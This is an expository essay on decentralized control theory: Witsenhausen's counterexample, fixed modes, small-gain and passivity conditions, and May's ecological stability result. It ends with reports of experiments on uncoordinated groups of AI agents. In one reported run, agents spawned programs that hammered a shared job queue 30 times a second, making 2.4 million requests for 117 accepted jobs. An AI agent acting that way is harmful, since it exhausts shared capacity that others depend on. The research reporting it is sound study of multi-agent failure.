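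They also tried a version of MAKER that votes on how to divide a task as well as on the answers. It solved all the five-digit multiplications in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication also has exact answers, so these results provide little evidence about tasks such as planning a project, where two good proposals may not match and a popular one may be wrong. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers could estimate the error rate in advance because they knew the correct move at every step. Without known answers, repeated votes can show how consistently a model gives the same answer, but not how often that answer is wrong.

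## What a controller loses by not knowing the whole

Separate controllers can do badly because they share too little information. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen devised a problem that shows how much harm this can do. It has only two controllers, and each acts once, but nobody has yet found the best rules for them in general.

### Two controllers and one number

The problem starts with a number x₀, drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The task is to bring it close to zero in two moves. The first controller measures x₀ exactly, but its move u₁ is costly. The second can move the number any distance for free, but its measurement y includes random noise n with a standard deviation of 1:

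x₁ = x₀ + u₁

y = x₁ + n

x₂ = x₁ − u₂

The first controller must choose u₁ from x₀ alone, and the second must choose u₂ from y alone. They share a single cost:

J = k² × (average of u₁²) + (average of x₂²)

If the second controller also received x₀, it could compute x₁ exactly and cancel it. The first controller could then do nothing, and the cost would be zero. All of the cost therefore comes from the second controller's missing information.

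Engineers had good reason to expect that the best rule here would be linear, meaning that each action is proportional to the measurement. Linear rules are optimal in problems of this kind when a single controller remembers all its measurements. Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu proved in 1972 that they are also optimal for several controllers if each one has the information behind every earlier action that affects its measurements. Witsenhausen's second controller lacks that information.

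Researchers usually test ideas on the case k = 0.2 and σ = 5. For this case, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) gives a cost of 0.96 for the best linear rules. Two linear rules reach this figure. The first controller removes about 4% of x₀ under one and about 96% under the other. Both are only slightly better than having the first controller do nothing, which gives a cost of 0.962.

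### An action that carries a message

Witsenhausen found a much better rule. The first controller moves the number to +5 if it is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller then only has to tell +5 from −5, which is easy when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The cost falls to 0.404, and almost all of that comes from the first move.

Using more levels reduces the cost of the first move. For example, the first controller can round x₀ to the nearest multiple of 7. This moves the number by at most 3.5, and the average squared move is about 49/12, or 4.1, which adds 0.163 to the average cost. The second controller rounds its measurement to the nearest multiple of 7 and subtracts the result. It picks the wrong multiple only when the noise exceeds 3.5 in either direction, about once in 2,150 attempts. Each mistake leaves an error of 7, so mistakes add about 0.023 to the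 average cost.

| Rule for the first controller | Cost of its moves | Cost of the remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule (removing 4%) | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Move to +5 or −5 | 0.404 | Almost 0 | 0.404 |
| Round to a multiple of 7 | 0.163 | 0.023 | 0.186 |
| Best rule found by computer | | | 0.167 |

Under the rounding rule, a starting value of 4 moves to 7. Although 7 is further from zero, the move helps because the second controller can recognise 7 reliably and remove it without penalty. The first controller's action therefore both changes the plant and sends a message through it. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) describes this as the first controller encoding the state. In Athans's example, a local controller could hide its measurements in the last digits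 of its reports because the link was perfect. Here, noise would obscure those digits, so the message has to be coarse.

Sanjoy Mitter and Anant Sahai showed in 1999 that the best linear rule can be worse than a nonlinear one by any factor. With k = 0.01 and σ = 100, for instance, the best linear rule has a cost of 0.9999, while rounding to multiples of 10 has a cost of about 0.0009, over 1,000 times lower.

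The message works only if both controllers use the same levels. If the second controller's levels are off by half a step, at 3.5, 10.5 and so on, it leaves an error of 3.5 almost every time. The total cost then rises to about 12.4, far more than if the first controller had done nothing. The controllers have no separate link for exchanging messages at run time, but their designers had to agree on the levels beforehand.

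### What is known about the optimum

The exact optimum for the standard case is still unknown, but in October 2026 Lu and Li determined the conditions under which linear rules are best. If σ is at most 0.5, the best rules are linear for every k. For larger σ, they are linear only if k is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ increases. The standard case has σ = 5 and k = 0.2. Their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98 for that σ, and k is far below it, so the best rules are nonlinear.

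Lu and Li also proved that the best first move in that region has no exact formula made of finitely many pieces that use only arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms. This is because the ratio of x₁ to x₀ does not approach a fixed value as x₀ grows. However, a simple rule may still perform almost as well as the best one.

Numerical searches therefore remain the practical approach. The lowest published cost appears to be 0.166897, which Tseng reported in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (2019) for rules very close to the best ones from 2017. This cost is probably near the optimum, since years of searching have produced only tiny improvements, but nobody has proved how near. Grover, Park and Sahai worked on looser guarantees in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010), and Lu and Li credit this line of research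 with rules whose cost is within a constant factor of the optimum for all values of k and σ.

Longer chains add another difficulty. In Zhu and Başar's version, each controller in the middle has to decode a message from its predecessor and encode one for its successor with the same action. Even with every controller except the last restricted to linear rules, a chain of three had three local optima. As the initial uncertainty grew, the best of the three changed abruptly at two points, so a designer who adjusted the rules gradually could get stuck at a local optimum that was no longer the best.

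The advantage of signalling also depends on how the designer measures success. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, replaced the average cost with the largest possible ratio of output size to disturbance size. Linear rules are optimal by that measure, so coarse levels do not improve the worst-case guarantee, even though they perform much better on average.

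### Why the best separate rules are hard to compute

In a simple example, two controllers each measure one of 10 possible values and choose one of 4 actions. A central controller that sees both measurements can treat each of the 100 combinations separately, comparing 16 pairs of actions for each, or 1,600 in total. Separate controllers can't do this, because the action one takes after measuring a 3 has to suit all 10 values the other might have measured. Each controller has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible rules for choosing an action from its own measurement, so there are about 1.1 trillion pairs of rules to compare.

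*Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986) proves that a version of Witsenhausen's team problem with whole numbers is NP-complete, which means that every known method for solving it can take exponentially long. *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem* (Olshevsky, 2019) shows that even finding a roughly optimal solution is hard in the worst case. With n possible starting values, guaranteeing a cost within a factor of nearly n² of the optimum is as hard as solving any NP-complete problem.

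These two results apply when the problem-setter can choose any probabilities. As Olshevsky points out, they have no implications for Witsenhausen's original problem, which uses normal distributions.

Tasks with many steps are harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for two or more controllers with partial information is NEXP-complete. It follows, without any unproven assumption, that no method can solve all such problems in polynomial time. A single controller with partial information can summarise everything it has measured as one set of probabilities for the state of the plant. Separate controllers have no common summary, so each must also allow for what the others may have measured. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra complexity to this lack of a common summary, and notes that making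 all observations public makes the problem centralised again.

Designers of power-station governors avoid this difficulty by using droop rather than searching for the best possible set of rules. Droop is simple enough to analyse, and it works well enough.

### Whether every good regulator is a model

The pendulum controllers and power-station governors use very little information about the whole system, so they seem to contradict the theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

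The theorem concerns a system that can be in several states, a regulator that knows the state perfectly and chooses an action, and an outcome that depends on the state and the action. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Its behaviour can therefore be written as a table that assigns an action to each state, and this table is the "model" in the paper's title.

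For the proof, suppose a room is usually at 20 degrees, but in mild weather the regulator tosses a coin between an action that gives 20 degrees and one that gives 22. Always choosing the first would make the temperature more predictable, so the coin-tossing regulator is not optimal. If both actions gave 20 degrees, the coin toss would be a harmless but unnecessary complication. Either way, the simplest optimal regulator has one action for mild weather.

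This result is much weaker than the title suggests. The table may assign one action to many states, so it doesn't have to preserve much of the system's structure. If a single action gives the same outcome in every state, the "model" is just that action. Predictability is also an odd measure of success, since a heater that held the room at exactly 40 degrees would be optimal whatever temperature was wanted. The theorem does not cover feedback over time or controllers with incomplete measurements, so it excludes almost every case in control engineering.

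John Wentworth argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the claim that a good regulator must make a model of its system is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing the system's variables or structure from information about them. The theorem shows only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it worked out the system's state and then chose an action, not that anything inside it does this. Wentworth proves a stronger version for a regulator that receives information before it learns which of many tasks it faces. If the regulator can keep only a compressed summary of that information, and the tasks are varied enough, the summary must include the probabilities of the system's possible states.

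In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a related result about agents that reliably achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps. Such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a predictive model of its environment. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. A governor has a single task and reacts only to the present frequency, so neither theorem implies that it must contain a model of the grid.

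Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. Their result applies much more widely than the 1970 theorem, but the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation. An observer can interpret even a very simple mechanism this way, so the result provides no evidence that a controller contains a detailed model.

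### What the internal model principle requires

Control engineers have a more specific result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established in 1976. If a linear feedback controller completely removes an error despite a persistent disturbance, and still does so when the plant changes slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The principle's assumptions and conclusions differ from those of the good regulator theorem, although Wikipedia presents it as that theorem restricted to differential equations.

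For a constant disturbance, the copy is simply an accumulator. Suppose a constant push of 1 acts on an error x at every step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + 1

A controller that responds only to the present error x, with u = −0.5x, lets the error settle at 2, where the correction of −1 balances the constant push of 1. If the controller also keeps a running total z of past errors and uses u = −0.5x − 0.1z, the total keeps changing until the error is exactly zero. By then z is 10, and the term −0.1z cancels the push by itself. The designer didn't need to know the size of the disturbance in advance, but did need to know that it would be constant. A disturbance that rises and falls like a sine wave would require an oscillator of the same frequency in the controller.

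The principle therefore requires a model of the disturbance, which can be far simpler than a model of the whole plant. It also explains why droop governors, which have no accumulator, leave the frequency slightly too low, and why the slower central layer needs an accumulator to remove the remaining error.

The principle does not require the model to be in a central component. Controllers that each regulate their own output can each have an accumulator. But several accumulators acting on one shared quantity can conflict, as the two isochronous governors did.

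### Stability needs less than optimality

Separating stability from optimality largely resolves the apparent conflict. To keep the chain of pendulums upright, a designer needed only an upper limit on the force that tips each mass over, but minimising the control effort required displacements from the whole chain. Stability is not an issue in Witsenhausen's problem, because the quantity to be minimised stays finite even if the first controller does nothing. All the difficulty lies in reducing that quantity.

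Stability is not always easy to achieve, because some plants have fixed modes, motions that separate linear controllers cannot alter whatever their gains. Where separate controllers can stabilise a plant, their designers can often work from bounds, but an optimal design needs the details.

The information may also be divided among the components. In the rounding rule, one controller contains the encoding procedure and the other the decoding procedure, and neither is useful alone. Link prices and utility functions on the internet are divided in the same way. Designers can also do the modelling in advance and leave only the result, such as a gain or a droop setting, in the device.

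In 2010, Cédric Langbort and Jean-Charles Delvenne studied what happens when nobody has a model of the whole, even at design time. They considered linear plants made of connected parts. Each designer received the equations for only one part and had to choose its controller without consulting the others. In the worst case, the resulting controllers performed at least twice as badly as the optimum for the discrete-time plants they considered, and arbitrarily badly for continuous-time plants. These are worst cases over all possible connections between the parts, so weakly connected parts may do much better.

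### Shared goals instead of shared measurements

Controllers may need less communication if each has information about the others' goals. *Decentralized Control and Decentralized Adaptive Control* (Narendra, 2006) studied connected subsystems whose outputs each had to follow a planned path. The controllers had to estimate the strength of the connections during operation. When the controllers treated their neighbours' influence as an ordinary disturbance, the errors never disappeared, and in some simulations the whole system became unstable.

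Narendra then gave every controller the planned paths of all the subsystems. Each controller calculated its neighbours' influence as if they were exactly on their paths. The result is wrong at first, but it becomes more accurate as the subsystems get closer to their paths. Narendra and colleagues proved for several classes of system that all the deviations eventually reach zero without the controllers communicating at run time.

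The errors could become enormous before that happened. In a simulation of six subsystems over 100,000 time steps, each broadcast its actual output whenever its error exceeded a threshold. These are the results for one of the six:

| Error that triggered a broadcast | Number of broadcasts | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 100,000 | 33 |
| 5 | 313 | 41 |
| 10 | 108 | 51 |
| 20 | 56 | 141 |
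| No broadcasts | 0 | About 10²⁵ |

Any real machine would break long before its overshoot reached 10²⁵, and Narendra concluded that the version without communication was not practical. But broadcasting at only 0.3% of the time steps gave almost the same result as broadcasting at every step. The simulations assumed that messages arrived instantly and without noise, so results over real links would be somewhat worse.

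Besides shared goals, the proof also requires a minimum gain. For the simplest class of systems, one of each controller's gains must exceed a value proportional to N − 1, where N is the number of subsystems, and to the square of the strength of the strongest connection, so the designer needs an upper limit on both N and that strength. As in the first worked example, the safe gain depends on the size of the group, but here the gain can be too low rather than too high.

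A controller can have incomplete information about its goals, just as it can about the plant. Belabbas (2011), in *Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and information flow*, considers vehicles that must hold a formation defined by the distances between them. Each vehicle might be given only the target distances it is responsible for, or some of the others as well. If the vehicles together are given too few distances, they can satisfy all of them and still form the wrong shape. Belabbas also cites an earlier result that vehicles could hold one particular formation stably only if they were given more than their own target distances.

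## Conditions under which local rules produce a stable whole

A few general results in control theory account for most of the engineering cases. A designer can use one of them to determine whether suitable local rules exist. The others give conditions under which parts that behave well on their own can be connected safely.

### Fixed modes

Suppose a quantity x grows by itself and only controller 2 can push it:

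x′ = x + u₂

Controller 1 measures x but cannot change it, while controller 2 can change x but measures nothing. Without control, x doubles about every 0.7 time units. A central controller could set controller 2's action to u₂ = −2x, which gives x′ = −x, so x would decay to zero. Separate controllers cannot achieve this, because controller 2 can only follow a schedule of actions chosen in advance. If two possible starting values of x differ by 0.001, that difference still doubles about every 0.7 time units under any given schedule, so no schedule can bring both to zero.

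The growing motion in this example is a fixed mode, a concept that Wang and Davison introduced in 1973. When each local controller sets its action by multiplying its own measurement by a constant gain, a mode is fixed if no choice of gains changes it. Controllers with memory cannot move a fixed mode either if their rules are linear and do not change over time, but they can bring every other mode as close as the designer likes to any chosen rate of decay. Such rules can therefore stabilise a plant exactly when all its fixed modes die out by themselves.

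Wang and Davison's proof left out some difficult steps. *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures* (Alavian and Rotkowitz, 2017) supplies them, extends the result to controllers that share some measurements, and derives a procedure for constructing the controllers.

The remedy in the example is a path from controller 1 to controller 2. A radio link would do, but the plant itself can also provide one. Suppose controller 1 can move a second quantity z, which controller 2 measures:

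x′ = x + u₂

z′ = −3z + u₁

With u₁ = x and u₂ = −4z, both x and z decay to zero. Controller 1 makes z follow x, and controller 2 responds to z. As in Witsenhausen's problem, one controller's action conveys information to the other.

Gong and Aldeen (1997), in *Stabilization of Decentralized Control Systems*, worked out which fixed modes disappear if the rules can change over time. They draw an arrow from one controller to another if the first one's actions affect the second one's measurements. If following the arrows can lead from any controller to any other, then separate controllers can stabilise any plant that a central controller could, though their rules may have to vary over time. In the original example, no arrow leads from controller 1 to controller 2, so no rules of any kind will work.

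Fixed modes were not the difficulty in the engineering cases. Each pendulum controller measures and moves its own mass, and each governor measures the frequency that it helps to correct. Spain's renewable plants could measure and influence the local voltage, but the rule they followed did not depend on it.

### Weak links between stable parts

Whether stable parts stay stable when engineers connect them depends on the strength and direction of the links, as IEEE's *Interconnected systems* explains. The small-gain theorem uses only the strength. Suppose that, once the effects of the starting values have faded, two subsystems satisfy

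|x₁| ≤ g₁₂ × (largest |x₂|) + d₁

|x₂| ≤ g₂₁ × (largest |x₁|) + d₂

The gains g₁₂ and g₂₁ limit how strongly each subsystem responds to the other, and d₁ and d₂ are the effects of outside disturbances. Substituting the second line into the first gives

|x₁| ≤ (d₁ + g₁₂d₂) / (1 − g₁₂g₂₁)

This limit holds if the product of the two gains is below 1, so one gain may be greater than 1 if the other is small enough. With gains of 2 and 0.4 and disturbances of 1, x₁ cannot exceed 15 and x₂ cannot exceed 7. The guarantee weakens as the product approaches 1. Raising the second gain to 0.49 increases the limit on x₁ to 150.

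Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, extended the theorem to any number of subsystems, including nonlinear ones. When the gains are constants, the condition is that the spectral radius of the table of gains must be below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks each time its effects pass through the network. If n members all influence each other with gain g, each receives n − 1 contributions, and the condition becomes

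(n − 1)g < 1

If every member influences every other, the gain must stay below 0.25 in a group of five, below 0.1 in a group of 11, and below 0.01 in a group of 101. If each member has only two neighbours, the limit is 0.5 for a group of any size. New members make a group less stable only if they add to the influences on existing members.

The stability condition for solar inverters has the same form. The theorem is much less informative about lines of cars. Each car affects only the cars behind it, so no effect returns to its source, and the spectral radius is zero even if every car amplifies errors by a factor of 1.1. The theorem guarantees that errors in a finite line stay bounded, but the bound may be far too large for any real road.

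*A Lyapunov-based small-gain theorem for infinite networks* (2019) covers networks with infinitely many subsystems, where some conditions that work for finite networks fail. It also requires a spectral radius below 1. In an endless line of cars, the spectral radius equals the gain from one car to the next, so the condition is almost the same as string stability.

### Links that fail or change

The example with x and z is stable only while controller 2 can measure z. If it loses that measurement, x grows again. The engineer Dragoslav Siljak introduced connective stability in *Stability of Large-Scale Systems under Structural Perturbations* (1972) to describe systems without this weakness. A connectively stable system remains stable when its parts disconnect and reconnect during operation. In *Large-Scale Systems*, Siljak multiplies each link by a factor between 0 (cut) and 1 (full strength)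 and requires stability for every combination of factors, including combinations that change over time.

Because all the links may fail at once, each part must be stable on its own. A simple test that guarantees connective stability in linear systems compares each part's damping d(i) with the total strength of the links into it:

d(i) > |a(i,1)| + |a(i,2)| + … + |a(i,n)|, leaving out a(i,i)

The chain of pendulums shows how such a test works. In the matrix that determines its stability, each mass has a restoring term of c + 2k − f, and its two neighbours contribute 2k. The test therefore requires c > f, so a gain just above f works for any number of masses and any spring stiffness. With a gain of 0.19, the 27-mass chain stays upright only because of its springs and could fall if enough of them broke, whereas each mass would stay up without springs if the gain were above 0.2.

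*Stability of large dynamical systems using Gershgorin Disc Theorem* (Patil and Meena, 2026) applies a row-by-row test of this kind to simulated networks of 2,000 parts, including a few highly connected hubs. In the paper's examples, the row for the most connected hub largely determined whether the network was stable. The test can greatly overestimate how fast disturbances grow, so a network that fails it may still be stable. In one unstable network, disturbances grew at a rate of about 11, while the test gave an upper limit of 351.

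For more complicated parts, Siljak's method has two levels. An engineer first shows that each part is stable alone and summarises its distance from equilibrium in a single number. A small upper-level model then describes how strongly these numbers can affect each other. If this model passes a stability test, the whole system is connectively stable. Siljak offered this as rigorous support for Herbert Simon's argument that complex systems evolve reliably when they form from simpler, stable parts. Xu and Ugrinovskii (2013), in *Decentralized Measurement Feedback Stabilization of Large-scale Systems via Control Vector Lyapunov Functions*, adapted the method to design controllers that use only local measurements. To build the upper-level model, the engineer still needs limits on the strength of all the links.

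### Large random systems

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May considered what happens when nobody chooses the links. He assumed n species, each of which would return to equilibrium at a rate of 1 on its own. A fraction C of the possible links exist, and their strengths are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. May found that a large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

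σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. With σ = 0.2 and every possible link present, the limit is about 25 species. If all the links had a strength of 0.2 and reinforced each other, the condition (n − 1)g < 1 would allow only five. Random signs partly cancel, so the limit depends on the square root of n.

Many ecologists had believed that complexity made ecosystems more stable, and May's result started a long debate. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, showed that the signs of the links strongly affect stability. A predator gains from its prey while the prey loses, so their two links have opposite signs. Two species that help each other have two positive links, and two competitors have two negative ones. The table applies their formulas to systems in which 10% of the possible links exist and each species has a damping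 of 1.

| Signs of the links | Largest stable system, σ = 0.1 | Largest stable system, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite within each pair | About 7,600 | About 30,300 |
| Random | About 1,000 | About 4,000 |
| The same within each pair, positive in some pairs and negative in others | About 370 | About 1,500 |
| All positive | About 126 | About 250 |

In the first three rows, halving the strength of the links allows four times as many species, but when all the links are positive it allows only twice as many. Hogg and Huberman's results for unbiased and biased errors in smart matter follow the same pattern.

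Dividing a system into groups can also help stabilize it. May cited simulations in which systems of 12 species with 15% of the possible links were almost never stable. When the links instead connected species only within three separate groups of four, 35% of the systems were stable.

*Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) treats May's model as a null model, a baseline for comparison with real systems. Engineers choose their links, so May's result does not imply that large engineered systems must be unstable. It is more relevant to systems that grow without anyone checking the links, though even those are rarely random. Realistic structure does not necessarily make a system more stable. Allesina and Tang found that predator-prey networks arranged like real food webs were less stable than ones with the same kinds of links placed at random.

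### Parts that cannot create energy

The published abstract of *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* adds that predator-prey networks can be arbitrarily large and still stable if each pair is tightly coupled. A system with two parts shows why:

x₁′ = −x₁ + 10x₂

x₂′ = −x₂ − 10x₁

Each part responds to the other with a gain of 10, so the product is 100, far above the small-gain limit of 1. The system is nevertheless stable. If V = x₁² + x₂² represents its stored energy, then

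V′ = −2x₁² + 20x₁x₂ − 2x₂² − 20x₁x₂ = −2V

The two link terms cancel because the links only move energy between the parts, while the damping removes it. The energy would decay at the same rate even if the links were a thousand times stronger. But if both links were positive, they would reinforce each other and a disturbance would grow at a rate of 9.

Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, uses this argument to re-examine May's result. Thorne splits the links between each pair of species into a balanced exchange, which has no effect on the total energy, and a remaining imbalance. The system is stable if the damping of the least damped species exceeds the fastest growth that the imbalances could cause. The two effects in a pair can cancel without being equal in size. If they were 10 and −2 in the example, the link terms would still cancel with the energy defined as x₁²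 + 5x₂². In a larger network, one set of weights has to keep the combined imbalance of all the pairs small enough for the damping to overcome.

Engineers call a part passive if it can never give out more energy than it has stored or received. For a part with input u, output y and stored energy V, this means

V′ ≤ uy

Suppose two passive parts form a feedback loop, with u₁ = −y₂ and u₂ = y₁. Their total energy changes by at most −y₂y₁ + y₁y₂ = 0, so the pair cannot create energy either. More passive parts can join in the same way. Unlike the small-gain condition, passivity sets no limit on the number of parts or the strength of their links. The system also needs some damping for motion to die out, since a frictionless pendulum is passive but swings forever.

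Passivity explains why the springs between the pendulums are harmless. Once each controller pushes back harder than gravity pulls its mass over, the mass behaves as if an ordinary spring held it upright. The dampers in the Taipei steel frame were also safe because they could only absorb energy. Kelly and colleagues' proof for internet senders has a similar form, but uses the network's overall objective in place of energy.

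Delay can destroy passivity. An actuator that responds after a delay T pushes with a force of −c x(t − T). For a short delay, this is roughly

−c x + cT v

where v is the velocity. The second term pushes in the direction of motion, so it adds energy, and the mass's own damping has to be greater than cT to remove it. This is the same limit on delay that Hogg and Huberman found. For the same reason, passivity alone cannot guarantee stability for senders with long round trips or for governors with slow turbines.

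Passivity also does not apply to a line of cars that measure only the gap ahead. A spring pulls on both of its ends, but a car that reacts to the car in front exerts no force on it, and the reacting car's engine can add energy. Passivity does not help with votes among flight computers either, because those depend on enough computers being right. In the Spanish blackout, the effects of disconnections reinforced each other, and links that reinforce each other in this way are safe only when they are weak.

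### Fast local layers and slow supervisors

Many of the engineering cases combine a fast local layer with a slower supervisor. Suppose a supervisor sends a target r to a local layer with two stages, such as a valve and a turbine. Each stage moves towards its input at a rate a, and the supervisor adjusts r to bring the output x to zero:

p′ = a(r − p)

x′ = a(p − x)

r′ = −kx

The system is stable only if k is less than 2a. It settles without swinging back and forth only if k is below about 0.15a, which makes the supervisor at least roughly seven times slower than each stage of the local layer. A faster supervisor keeps changing the target before its previous changes have taken effect.

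The power grid, the self-adjusting solar inverters and the highway trial near Nashville each have control layers that run at different speeds. In Hogg and Huberman's hierarchy, the managers use averages over space and time, so they can run more slowly than the controllers below them and perhaps do more complex calculations.

A safe design also requires the local layer to be stable when the supervisor does nothing, as the grid's governors are. Running the layers at different speeds cannot resolve conflicting targets. NERC warned about plant controllers that cancel the governors' response, and slowing those controllers down would only make them cancel it later.

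### The engineering cases compared

| System | Shared signal | Source of the signal | What each part must do | What remained central | What caused trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulums with local controllers | None | – | Use a high enough gain, with little delay | The designers' choice of gain | Weak or failed actuators, long delays |
| Market for smart matter | Price | An auction, broadcasts or a wire | Follow its demand formula | Usually the calculation of the price | Poorly chosen constants and too little initial wealth in the steel-frame test |
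| Grid frequency | Frequency | The physics of the rotors | Respond in proportion and keep capacity in reserve | Slow correction in each control area | Solar installations with the same shutdown threshold |
| Spanish voltage control | None for the whole grid, only local voltages | Local power flows and equipment | Respond to the local voltage and stay connected | Manual switching of reactors | Fixed power factors, and disconnections that raised the voltage |
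| Internet congestion control | Packet losses or delays along each route | Queues in routers | Slow down when the route is congested | The design of the common rule | Packets resent too early, and senders with different rules |
| Lines of cars | None, or the leader's position | The leader's radio | Keep a long enough time gap | Nothing in commercial cruise control, a speed planner in the highway trial | Short time gaps and delayed responses |
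| Flight computers | The selected command | A voter | Use the same inputs and stay close to the others in timing | The voter, or several copies of it | Timing differences and shared design faults |

The central part was often a rule that designers gave every component, such as a droop setting or a congestion rule, rather than a device that ran the system. Several of the failures, including those involving Germany's shutdown threshold and Spain's fixed power factors, happened after the components changed but the rules did not.

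### What designers can check one part at a time

| Condition | What a designer can check for one part | What requires information about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No unstable fixed modes | Very little | A model of the plant, and of what each controller measures and moves |
| Small gain | How strongly the part responds to each of its neighbours | All the gains, or limits on their size and number |
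| Connective stability | Whether its damping exceeds the total strength of the links into it | Whether anyone will add or strengthen links |
| Passivity | Whether the part can create energy | Whether the links conserve energy and act without delay |
| Separation of speeds | How quickly the part settles | The speeds and targets of the other layers |

Passivity comes closest to a standard that a manufacturer could test on one device and then apply to a group of any size. A car manufacturer can also measure the gain from one car to the next, but the result covers a whole line only if the other cars behave similarly. May's condition requires only the number of parts and the statistics of their links, but it gives the probability that a large random system is stable and can't guarantee that a particular system will be.

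All these conditions assume that each component's responses have known, fixed limits, which is a strong assumption for AI agents. Connective stability allows links to vary, but only within limits chosen in advance. Suppose each of five parts influences every other with a gain of 0.2, so the spectral radius is 0.8 and the small-gain condition holds. If one part starts responding three times as strongly to the others, the spectral radius rises to about 1.06 and stability is no longer guaranteed, even though the other four parts have not changed since they passed their tests.

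## How groups of AI agents behave without a coordinator

The stability conditions from control theory assume that engineers know how strongly each part responds to the others. Engineers can set this response for a governor or an inverter, but nobody sets it for a language model, so researchers have to measure it by letting agents interact. Several teams did this in 2026, mostly with copies of one model in simple games or shared workspaces. Many of the agent groups failed in ways that resemble the engineering cases, though the two often differ when agents act on what they expect others to do.

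### Many agents and one signal

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents, all running the same small GPT model, choose daily between two identical roads. If n agents take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. Each agent received its own travel times from the previous five days, and in some runs the whole group also received a daily message.

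| Daily message | Typical travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's emptier road | 64 minutes |
| The same name, with a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, almost every agent changed roads every day. In one run, a split of 21 to 29 became 29 to 21 and then 2 to 48, and the agents kept moving back and forth. This closely resembles the worked example with too many controllers. Switching away from a slow road is a reasonable correction for one driver, but the combined correction was much larger than the imbalance. If the agents had chosen roads by tossing coins, the average trip would have taken about 61 minutes.

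The warning produced a different failure. About 96% of the agents stayed on one road, although any one of them could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. This pattern lasted for all 100 days of the longest runs. The agents often said they expected others to rush to the empty road, but hardly any did. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its decision, but they fit the pattern. The engineering cases have no equivalent, because a governor responds to the frequency and not to predictions of what other governors will do.

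Giving agents different information shortened the average travel time. It was 71 minutes in groups of 20 that received yesterday's travel times, and fell to 65 when Ezaki and colleagues sent five of the 20 the warning instead, because the two kinds of response partly cancelled out. The effect of the warning also depended on the model. It added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning, so newer models do not necessarily do better.

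In a later experiment, reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, so a good division of the jobs would have finished all 16 in two rounds. When GPT-6 Luna agents received the previous round's request counts, all 16 chose A. The ten rejected agents then all switched to B, so the group had finished only half the jobs after two rounds. The eight agents still waiting all returned to A. All 12 groups followed this same pattern, and they finished sooner when the researchers hid the counts.

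The researchers also tested a single final round with nine jobs left. Every agent received a record showing that server A had just recovered from a failure. The agents could have completed eight jobs by sending at least six requests to A and at least two to server B. With four of the five models, they sent nearly all nine to A and completed about six. Agents with identical prompts all choose A with the same probability. If they choose independently, they can complete at most 7.4 jobs on average, which happens when that probability is 0.74. To do better, they need something that distinguishes them from one another.

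Ezaki and colleagues therefore added a random number to each prompt, without any instruction to use it. When each agent got a different number, groups running GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs instead of 6. When all nine agents got the same number, they completed only 5.12, because some whole groups moved to B together. Different numbers also helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but Haiku and Luna barely changed their choices. Random shutdown thresholds for German solar inverters use the same idea. The thresholds are more dependable because a designer sets how each number affects the device, whereas the effect of a number in a prompt depends on the model.

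Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme overload. Agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon started programs that sent requests 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. As in congestion collapse, repeated requests used up the capacity that useful work needed. Internet senders recovered by adopting a common rule for slowing down. The agents had no such rule, and an agent that slowed down alone would probably have got even fewer jobs through. Anthropic reports these figures for only one run, so they do not show how often this happens.

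### The same choice many times over

Agents also make identical choices when they have no signal to react to. In another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". When a group had to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to each other first.

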